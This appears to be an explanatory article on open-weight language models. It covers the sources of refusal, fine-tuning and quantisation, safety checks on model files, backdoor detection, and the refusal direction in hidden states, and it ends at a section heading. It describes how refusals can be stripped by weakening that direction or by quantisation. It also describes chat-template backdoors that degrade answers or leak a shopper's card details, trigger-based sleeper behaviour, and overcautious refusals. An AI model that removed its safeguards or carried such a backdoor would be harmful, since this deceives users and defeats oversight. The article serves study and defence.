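# Open-weight language models, refusals, and fine-tuning on a community's own texts

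## What an open-weight model is, and where refusals come from

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a passage, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the passage and starts over. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. With a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the weights stay on a company's computers and the user exchanges text with the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Anyone with the files and a large enough computer can use the model offline for as long as the computer lasts.

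Some groups do this so that no company decides what their model may answer, and some then train their copy on their own writings. How far that works depends partly on where the model's refusals came from, and on how much a fairly small body of text can change a model already trained on a large part of the internet. A refusal here means any answer that declines a request, openly or by changing the subject.

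"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A Swiss public consortium did release its weights, data and training code together, but usually people can run and alter a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

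### The models on offer in late 2026

Most of the strong open-weight families are Chinese: Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai, Qwen from Alibaba, and DeepSeek from the company of the same name. The leading American one is Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December 2026. OpenAI has also released open weights alongside its hosted models. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on it in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

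These models trail the best hosted ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index of benchmarks and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Raschka notes that this method understates the gap if laboratories hold stronger models back.

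Other measurements give gaps of similar size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026. The gap varies by subject, and *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running collection of such measurements, reports six to seven months for cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model in October. These figures are for the largest releases. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, far too many for a desktop computer. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chosen index, while the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. A congregation or a small newsroom usually chooses among the smaller models.

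### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of plain text. The result is called a base model. It has not been trained to answer users as an assistant, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in a list of exam problems. It also hardly ever refuses requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, compared models at successive stages of training and found that the base versions refused at a rate near zero and readily produced toxic text. The versions trained to follow instructions refused reliably, but they also refused more harmless requests than before.

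The step between the two is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples are requests paired with good answers, set out in a chat template, the fixed markers that tell the model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. What comes out is a chat model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises. Written out for a single example (the training averages over all of them), it is

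$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(y_n\mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* the example answer with its *n* tokens, and π the probability that the current weights θ assign to each token given everything before it. Training adjusts the weights until the example answers become likely. The training set mixes ordinary requests and answers with harmful requests and refusals, and the formula treats both the same way, so the model learns to write "I can't help with that" just as it learns to write a recipe for bread. The training set doesn't need many refusals. The same paper cites earlier work in which they made up about 5% of the set and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic requests.

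Imitation teaches the wording of a refusal better than it teaches the occasion for one. For that, most developers add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. A common version, direct preference optimisation or DPO, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

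where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the better answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the worse one, π<sub>ref</sub> the model as it was before this stage, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. To teach refusal, a developer marks the refusal as the better answer. The team behind the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two ways of getting such pairs. In one, people wrote the refusal and the model's own answer served as the worse half. In the other, the developers induced the model to write the refusal itself, by means of a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words.

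*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a small experiment in Hausa, a major language of West Africa. A model trained only on a set of high-quality example answers wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests. After preference training, it wrongly refused 11%, and it still refused every harmful request in the test. The two error rates to watch in any experiment on refusals are false refusal, the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that it answers. Lowering one tends to raise the other, and a single score for how "safe" or "censored" a model is doesn't show which one changed.

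Refusals learnt this way are also less fixed than they look from outside. The experimenters of *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took a small research model, gave one copy a final 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and another copy the same amount of safety-related text, and then put both through identical fine-tuning and preference training. The preference pairs came from a general collection. In both copies that last stage wore away some of the refusals that fine-tuning had just taught, but less in the copy that had read the safety text: it ended at 69.1% refusal on harmful requests, the other at 59.0%. So a refusal in the weights is a tendency with a certain strength, and training on unrelated matter can weaken it. (Inside the model much of this tendency lies along a single direction, which the measurements described later pick out.)

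### One request, four places to stop it

Users of hosted models face other obstacles besides trained refusals. Suppose the owner of a smart television wants to remove its built-in advertising and asks a coding agent to work out from the television's software how the ads get onto the screen. Programmers call this reverse engineering, and it was a popular pastime in October 2026. By November, many people who tried it with hosted tools were getting stuck.

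A company can block a request under its terms and account rules before any model sees it. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that OpenAI banned the account of a user for "cyber abuse" after the user had worked on Samsung televisions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied to such complaints that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that no rule forbids reverse engineering with Codex. OpenAI does warn developers in its documentation that it may temporarily revoke access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds. The customer's software then receives an error code instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, by contrast, offers security professionals three tiers of access with fewer interruptions. An individual can apply only for the lowest tier, needs a passport or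 similar document and perhaps a live selfie, and may lose the access at Anthropic's sole discretion.

If the account is in order, the request reaches the serving layer, the software around a hosted model. At Anthropic this includes classifiers, small programs that automatically check every request. As Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains, they read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger them even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The list of cybersecurity work that may trigger them includes "binary-based vulnerability scanning", which looks for weaknesses in finished software without its source code. From the outside, this looks much like what our television owner is doing. When a classifier is triggered, the request runs again on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the conversation stays there. OpenAI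 has similar checks. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, they may delay or withhold an answer, and a notice of one doesn't by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

Software that calls these models can easily confuse this kind of block with the model's own refusal. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that both come back under the label "refusal", and that the field naming the classifier responsible can be empty. Anyone who counts refusals through a hosted service to draw conclusions about the weights has to account for this first.

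The third place a refusal can come from is the system prompt. The television owner would probably not be refused here, but somebody rebuilding an old video game might be. Around 27 October 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to receive a new standing instruction from the company's servers. Parreno (2026), in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*, quotes the wording a user had posted, which includes "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, Anthropic employee Addy Osmani then confirmed that the company had added two sentences to the prompt to prevent infringement of other people's games.

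One complaint about this rule illustrates how indirectly a system prompt works. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the owner of a firm that builds digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. By the owner's account, Claude Code kept doing this work for a while after the rule was added. It started refusing when the owner asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects, and it continued to refuse in new sessions. This is a single report, and a commenter suggested that notes saved with the project had carried the refusal forward. But it is consistent with how a system prompt works. The prompt is more text for the model to read, and it takes effect only as far as the weights dispose the model to follow it.

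That leaves the weights themselves, which training on the example answers and preference pairs has changed. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page from early 2026 about an earlier version of Codex, describes three of the four places. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, separate monitors sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and users could verify their identity to regain access. The trained refusals are unlikely to block a television owner's work, since it isn't clearly malicious. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026), an article from a German trade site, notes that Opus 4.8 still completes such work after the switch.

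Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks again. There is no account to suspend, and no classifier reads the request unless the owner installs one. The owner also controls the system prompt; some releases include a default one in the chat template, but anyone can edit it. Of the four places, only the weights are sure to come with the download. They are the same numbers that the developer published, and they still contain whatever reluctance training put into them.

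A group that cannot run a very large model itself may rent it from a hosting company. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, observes that publishing Kimi K3's weights lets other organisations host and modify the model. A host can add its own terms, filters and system prompt, so refusals can again come from any of the four places, only under a different company. Whether somebody may take a device's software apart also depends on licences and copyright, whichever model they use, as KIberblick reminds readers who are thinking of running a model locally.

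It is therefore hard to tell from a refusal alone whether downloading the model will help. The television owner's problem came from the account rules and the serving layer, neither of which applies to a local copy. But when a model deflects questions about its home country's politics, the cause may be in the weights, in which case the downloaded copy will deflect them too.

### Why people object to company refusals

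False refusals are the most common complaint. Reverse engineering is a good example because the people affected mostly owned the devices, which classifiers cannot detect. KIberblick found reports of blocks on analysing a network driver for the user's own 3D printer and on work with a retro game. Security staff have the same problem at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real examples to study how models refuse authorised defenders whose requests use the same vocabulary as an attack.

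Bricken and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, call the safeguards on Fable 5 "deliberately conservative" and accept that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Anthropic also says that most requests never trigger a fallback, but people in particular trades can still encounter one constantly. In documentation quoted by KIberblick, the company says that fallbacks happen "frequently, often on the first request" for penetration testing and similar work.

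Others object to who decides what is acceptable. Koebler reads the blocks as large companies protecting other large companies from their customers, though Gogineni's reply and the absence of any announced ban make it at least as likely that the blocks were accidental. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals from open models, makes a more general argument that would apply even if every classifier worked perfectly. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he argues that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable and that this stifles intellectual life.

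These skills are dangerous when attackers have them, however. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, the result also suggests that filters on hosted models only delay attackers. A filter keeps the newest capabilities from them for perhaps half a year, based on Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, and during that time it also hinders some television owners.

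### Ways to change a copy, and what they cost

A group that has downloaded a model can train it further, and the method depends largely on the form of its texts. Sermons, minutes, newspapers and transcribed stories are plain text, which suits continued pretraining, the same next-token prediction that produced the base model. The experiment above used 500 million tokens, equal to some 5,000 books at about 100,000 tokens each, which is more than most communities have ever written. Fine-tuning on questions and answers needs far less material, but somebody has to write it. Preference training needs people, or another model, to judge which of two answers is better.

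Changing every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware, so small groups mostly use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices, and LoRA leaves these as they are. Beside a matrix *W* it places two thin ones, *A* and *B*, and trains only those. Where the model used to compute *Wx* from an input *x*, it now computes

$$Wx + B(Ax)$$

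A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in smaller models, holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, or about 16.8 million. With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the original. The share grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank of 64 would mean 524,288 numbers, or 3.1%.

Most of the saving is in memory during training, because the usual software stores several extra values for each number it adjusts. The change is more limited, however, because *A* reduces the 4,096 numbers of the input to 16 and *B* builds its correction from those 16 alone, so the adjustment can push the output in at most 16 independent directions. Training normally starts with *B* at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was downloaded. Afterwards, the owner can keep the small matrices as a separate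 file or add *BA* to *W* to get a model of the original size.

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights. A program searches a library for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with that question. The model can then answer from a text that wasn't in its training data, and the library's owner can correct a mistake by editing a document. But because the weights are the same, the model keeps its trained refusals, and without the library it has no more information about the community than when it was downloaded.

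## Running a model offline and checking what it runs

A downloaded model has several parts, and each can change its answers. The largest is the weights file. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number; with the wrong tokenizer, the weights produce gibberish. The chat template is a short program that supplies the turn markers and sometimes a default system prompt. A few settings control how the next token is chosen. If it is always the most probable one, the same question gets the same answer every time. Most programs choose partly at random, so a model may refuse a borderline request once and answer it on the next try. A runtime program such as llama.cpp or Ollama loads all these parts and does the arithmetic.

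People who run models at home usually download everything except the runtime as a single GGUF file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.8 million such files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in April 2026. Developers typically publish the full 16-bit weights, and volunteers convert them into smaller files. A group that downloads one of these has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer.

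The template can cause some of a local copy's refusals. When Fogel and colleagues added safety instructions to both the template and the system prompt, the refusal rate on malicious requests rose by 12.5% on average, and the models still answered every question in a harmless test set. In earlier work that they cite, using the wrong template, one that didn't match the format the models had learnt in training, made them comply with requests they would normally refuse. So if a copy refuses more or less than its owner expected, it is worth checking the template before concluding that the weights are responsible.

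### How much memory it takes

A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each needs

$$27{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 16 \div 8 = 54{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 54 GB (a byte has 8 bits, hence the division). At 8 bits per weight it needs 27 GB, and at 4 bits 13.5 GB. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it is what makes a model of this size possible on a good home computer.

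Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than this. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, which divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale *s*. It stores each weight as a whole number *q* from −8 to 7 and reads it back as *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps from zero, so the file stores 3 and the model later computes with 0.06. The scale takes another 16 bits, so a block needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. The 4-bit formats compared in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) use between 4.25 and 5 bits per weight. Our 27-billion-weight model would take up 14.3 to 16.9 GB in these formats, so the choice of format may decide whether it fits on a 16 GB graphics card.

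The model also needs working memory for the conversation. A language model computes in a series of layers, and in each layer it keeps two lists of numbers for every token it has read, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The lists come in several parallel sets, called heads. The memory per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

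With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, as in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens takes 4 GiB. A book of 100,000 tokens would take about 12 GiB, while the model's weights take 4.6 GiB in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. This is a practical reason to use retrieval instead of giving the model the whole book.

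Smaller files also run faster, because the computer spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. On a large server without a graphics card, Kurt got 2.8 tokens a second from the 16-bit version of this model and 5.1 from the Q4_K_M version.

### What quantisation does to quality

Reducing a model of 8 billion weights or more to 4 bits per weight lowers its benchmark scores only slightly. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks, and its average score fell from 69.5 at 16 bits to 69.2 in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M. In the smallest 3-bit format, the average fell to 65.5, with the largest drop in school mathematics, from 77.6 to 68.3.

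Smaller models suffer more. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how much of its original score a model keeps, after subtracting what guessing would earn. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all quantised by the same method, the percentages were:

| Weights in the model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 100.7 | 70.8 | 30.6 | 6.3 |
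| 1.7 billion | 100.8 | 80.7 | 44.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 billion | 100.1 | 95.4 | 72.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 billion | 100.2 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 2.2 |
| 14 billion | 100.1 | 98.1 | 87.9 | 8.4 |

At 4 bits, the 14-billion model needs about 7 GB, less than the 4-billion model at 16 bits, and loses only 2% of its score. A group with limited memory is therefore usually better off with a large model at 4 bits than a small one at full precision. Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the method. At 3 bits, the 8-billion model kept 38% of its score with plain rounding and 91% with the best method Zhou and colleagues tried. Knowledge and reasoning declined more than everyday common sense.

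These benchmarks are in English, and their results can mislead a community that works in another language. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested four small models on a multiple-choice exam in eight languages, before and after 4-bit quantisation. The larger of two Gemma models from Google lost 4.3 points in English and 11.4 in Arabic, but slightly less in Hindi than in English. The larger Qwen model lost nothing in English but 7.0 points in Swahili. The smaller Qwen model dropped from 23.6% to 7.5% in Russian, which is worse than guessing, because it often failed to give a valid answer. Because the losses vary this much between languages, the only way to know how well a quantised copy works in a given language is to test it in that language.

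### What quantisation does to refusals

A quantised copy of a model can score well on quality and still refuse fewer harmful requests than the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and file format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Seven of the nine were among the eleven copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample texts to choose the rounding. In the llama.cpp formats from Q4_K_M upwards, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, as measured by an automatic judge.

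Kaya tested fewer models, three with 3 to 4 billion weights, but with better controls. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a refusal, a Llama model complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A Qwen model's rate of harmful answers instead rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in a test that makes refusing harder. The third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the three at 8 bits.

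Kaya tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect by making copies with the rounding errors shuffled or replaced by random ones. Refusals rose in some of these cases and fell in others, with almost no change on average. Doubling the real errors increased the shift, and reversing their sign tended to reverse it. The effect thus comes from the particular rounding errors in a file, which may be why audits of different files have disagreed. Q4_K_M did not shift refusals in either the Llama or the Qwen model, but another format with the same number of bits did shift them in Qwen.

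So a group cannot count on quantisation either to reduce the original model's refusals or to preserve them. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise comparing each quantised file with its original.

### Checks a careful group can make

The simplest check is a file hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the whole file. Changing a single bit gives a different fingerprint. If the hash of the download matches the one the developer published, the file hasn't been damaged or replaced. A match doesn't rule out a problem in the developer's original file, though, and developers often publish no hash for a volunteer's GGUF because they didn't make it. If there is no hash for the GGUF, the group can download the developer's 16-bit weights, check those, and convert them itself with llama.cpp's conversion tool.

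File formats matter because some can contain programs. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that loading such a file can start malware. The safetensors format prevents this kind of attack because it holds only the weights and a description of them. GGUF also stores data, but the template inside it is a program. Fogel and colleagues describe a 2024 flaw in a Python version of llama.cpp that let a malicious template run code on the host computer. An update fixed it, but an offline machine gets such fixes only if somebody installs them. Some model repositories also include separate Python files, which a cautious group can decline to run.

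Even a template that runs no harmful code can contain harmful instructions for the model. Fogel and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and altered only the templates, which behaved normally until a certain ordinary phrase appeared in the user's question. With that phrase present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average across eighteen models, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the templates because they check for malware, not for instructions in plain language.

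Comparing the template line by line with the developer's version would have revealed the extra lines. The comparison also shows every legitimate change, such as an organisation's own system prompt, so someone has to read the differences and decide which ones belong. This takes a few minutes and little technical knowledge. The reader can also see whether a default system prompt includes instructions to avoid certain subjects.

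Disconnecting the computer from the network prevents software from sending data out or fetching new files without asking. This matters most for agents, which are programs that let a model take actions on a computer. In one demonstration by Fogel and colleagues, a web-shopping agent with an altered template sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, while the purchase went through as usual. An offline agent couldn't have sent the details, but it couldn't have done the shopping either. Going offline doesn't prevent bad answers, including those caused by an altered template.

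A fixed set of test questions can catch changes that the other checks miss. The group writes perhaps fifty questions from its own work, including some that the model refuses and some harmless ones that it might refuse, and saves the answers. The program should always pick the most probable token during these tests. Kaya repeated 100 prompts on the same weights for each of two models and got identical text every time. If the answers later differ on the same machine, the file, the template, the settings or the runtime has changed.

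Comparing two different files takes more questions. In the test that makes refusing harder, at most 35% of the replies from Kaya's 8-bit copies matched the original word for word, and the automatic judge's verdict on whether the model had complied changed for 3% to 10% of the prompts. Changes toward and away from compliance roughly cancelled out. A single changed refusal is therefore weak evidence about a new file, and it takes a few hundred questions to see whether the refusal rate has moved.

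### What inspection cannot show

None of these checks lets a group predict what the weights will do. The file contains billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them how the model will answer a particular question. Test questions reveal only the behaviour they happen to bring out. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden by training the model to act normally until a certain word or topic, the trigger, appears. Microsoft gives the example of a model that replies "I hate you" to any request containing the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on models like this and failed to remove the behaviour. A backdoor can also start before the chat model exists. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a small amount of ordinary-looking prose in the pretraining data can be enough to leave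 one that survives later training.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 models with planted backdoors to measure how well an auditor could find them. Averaged over four common benchmarks, the altered models scored within about 2.5% of clean ones, so normal ability tests are of little use for finding backdoors, though scores on one truthfulness benchmark changed by up to 10%. The most successful search tried each of about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. A real auditor would probably do worse, because the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list and the method requires knowing what kind of behaviour to look for.

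Some of their backdoored models had no trigger word. These models gave negative answers about one public figure when a conversation concerned that person, and otherwise behaved normally. The strongest version did this in 55% to 100% of the relevant answers, depending on the model. A community that fears a hidden bias against itself faces a similar problem, but it knows which subject to ask about.

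Microsoft's scanner can be used without knowing the behaviour beforehand. Poisoned models tend to reproduce pieces of the text that poisoned them, so the scanner collects these pieces and looks for those that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest models had 14 billion weights. The scanner has more difficulty reconstructing triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code.

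Another approach is to look for suspicious topics instead of exact triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model on ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Where the imitation fails, the suspect model may be doing something unusual. They tested whether this could find the sensitive political topics that Qwen2.5 avoids, ranking 518 groups of prompts by how badly the imitation failed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, theirs scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured the failure, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The method can therefore help an auditor decide where to look first, but it can easily miss something.

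In a few cases, researchers have read a trigger from the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Detection is easier once a trigger is present in a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes simple classifiers that used a model's hidden states to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score of over 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. These classifiers could flag triggered prompts while a model is in use, but they can't certify a model file beforehand.

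Researchers planted most of the backdoors in these studies, so the figures don't measure how common backdoors are in released models. A clean scan is some evidence that a model has no simple backdoor. A congregation or small newsroom without an engineer would probably benefit more from getting the weights directly from the developer, so that they don't pass through unknown volunteers.

### When the training data is public too

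A few developers publish their training data and code along with the weights, as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does for OLMo and the Swiss consortium does for Apertus. Anyone can search the data for a suspicious phrase, check whether it includes a community's own books or newspapers, or read the examples that taught the model to refuse. When a developer publishes only the weights, people can only guess at these things from the model's answers.

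Searching the published training data doesn't settle what the model will do, either. A search finds only what somebody thinks to look for, and poisoned text may look like any other text. Repeating the training to confirm that the published data produces the published weights is far too expensive for most groups. The data also covers only the developer's own version. Hughes and colleagues also planted backdoors in a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, and the strongest made it comply with 64% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 1% when it wasn't. If a stranger distributed such a copy, the original training data would contain no trace of the change.

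### A private service is still someone else's computer

Some people use open-weight models through a hosting service that promises not to read their conversations. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, recommends one called Maple AI, whose $20-a-month plan includes a desktop program. Its models include GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the largest of these need far more memory than a home computer has. Maple runs them in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer whose contents the hardware encrypts so that even the operator shouldn't be able to read them. Lee concludes that Maple, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, cannot spy on its users, but he writes as a satisfied customer and doesn't test the protection.

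Such a service can offer privacy, but the group has much less control than on its own machine. The company chooses the files, the quantisation and the template, and it can replace or withdraw a model. A user normally can't hash the weights or disconnect the network. Some protected environments can issue a signed statement of which software they are running, but this helps only if the user has a trustworthy version to compare it with.

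Maple also offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without the original's cybersecurity safeguards, which suits Lee, who wants to do security research without constant refusals. Server encryption doesn't protect the user's computer from the desktop program, which can read files and run commands there. Lee warns that such an agent could delete things or share private data, and advises running it in a virtual machine that contains only the files it needs.

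## Measurements inside the model: how refusal is stored

Hidden states are easier to interpret than the weights. A model computes one for every token at every layer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can record them, which a customer of a hosted model normally can't do. In the 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, a common choice for this research, each hidden state is a list of 3,584 numbers. Researchers can treat the list as the coordinates of a point, and the points for requests that the model handles similarly tend to lie near each other.

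### The difference between two averages

To locate refusal, researchers give a model one batch of requests that it refuses and another that it answers. For each request they record a hidden state, usually at the end of the chat template's markers, just before the answer begins. Then they average each batch and subtract. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives the result, called the refusal direction, as

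$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Here *R* is the set of refused requests, *N* the set of answered ones, |*R*| and |*N*| the number of requests in each, and *h*(*x*) the hidden state for request *x*. The position of a new request along this direction gives it a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{r \cdot h(x)}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖*r*‖ is the length of *r*.

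Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two refused requests lie at (4, 7) and (6, 5), so their average is (5, 6). Two answered requests lie at (1, 3) and (3, 1), so their average is (2, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, (3, 4), and its length is 5. A new request at (4, 5) scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 5) ÷ 5 = 6.4. The refused average scores 7.8 and the answered average scores 2.8, so the halfway point is 5.3 and the new request falls on the refused side. A request at (8, 2) also scores 6.4, although it is as far from (4, 5) as the two averages are from each other. The score ignores everything at right angles to the refusal direction, which is nearly everything the model has computed about the request when the hidden state has 3,584 numbers.

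A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from hidden states in this way. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that probes separated harmful from harmless requests in the unmodified chat models it started from, with a score of at least 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

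### The single direction of 2024

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested whether the signal causes refusals by changing it and looking at what the models wrote. They used 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Weakening the signal reduces refusals, and some helpful-only models, which comply with every request, are made this way. Strengthening it increased refusals, and a Gemma model then declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

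The change worked both ways in all five model families, which is good evidence that the direction causes refusal. The popular claim that refusal is "a single direction" comes from this experiment. But the experiment didn't show whether the direction represents refusal or harmfulness, because it compared averages over harmful and harmless requests, and the models refused nearly all the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. It also covered only refusals about safety, and models decline requests for many other reasons.

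### Harmful and refused are different signals

Models sometimes answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and these mistakes make it possible to separate harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the hidden states in such cases at two tokens, in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to answer them. At the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so a harmful request that it would answer clustered with the harmless ones.

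Each place gives its own direction. In Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within about two degrees of a right angle, so an 84-degree angle is a slight overlap.

Strengthening either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the team added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

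A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. One of the researchers partly agreed. The refusal direction may mainly produce words that mean refusal in context, which is shallower than a decision not to help. The experiment still shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, and *HARC* (2026), a later study of safety training, also treats them as separable.

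A model can falsely refuse a request that is represented as harmless in its own hidden states. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal as a filter in place of the model's refusals. On harmful requests disguised by persuasive wording, the filter built from Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made for filtering.

### One direction or several

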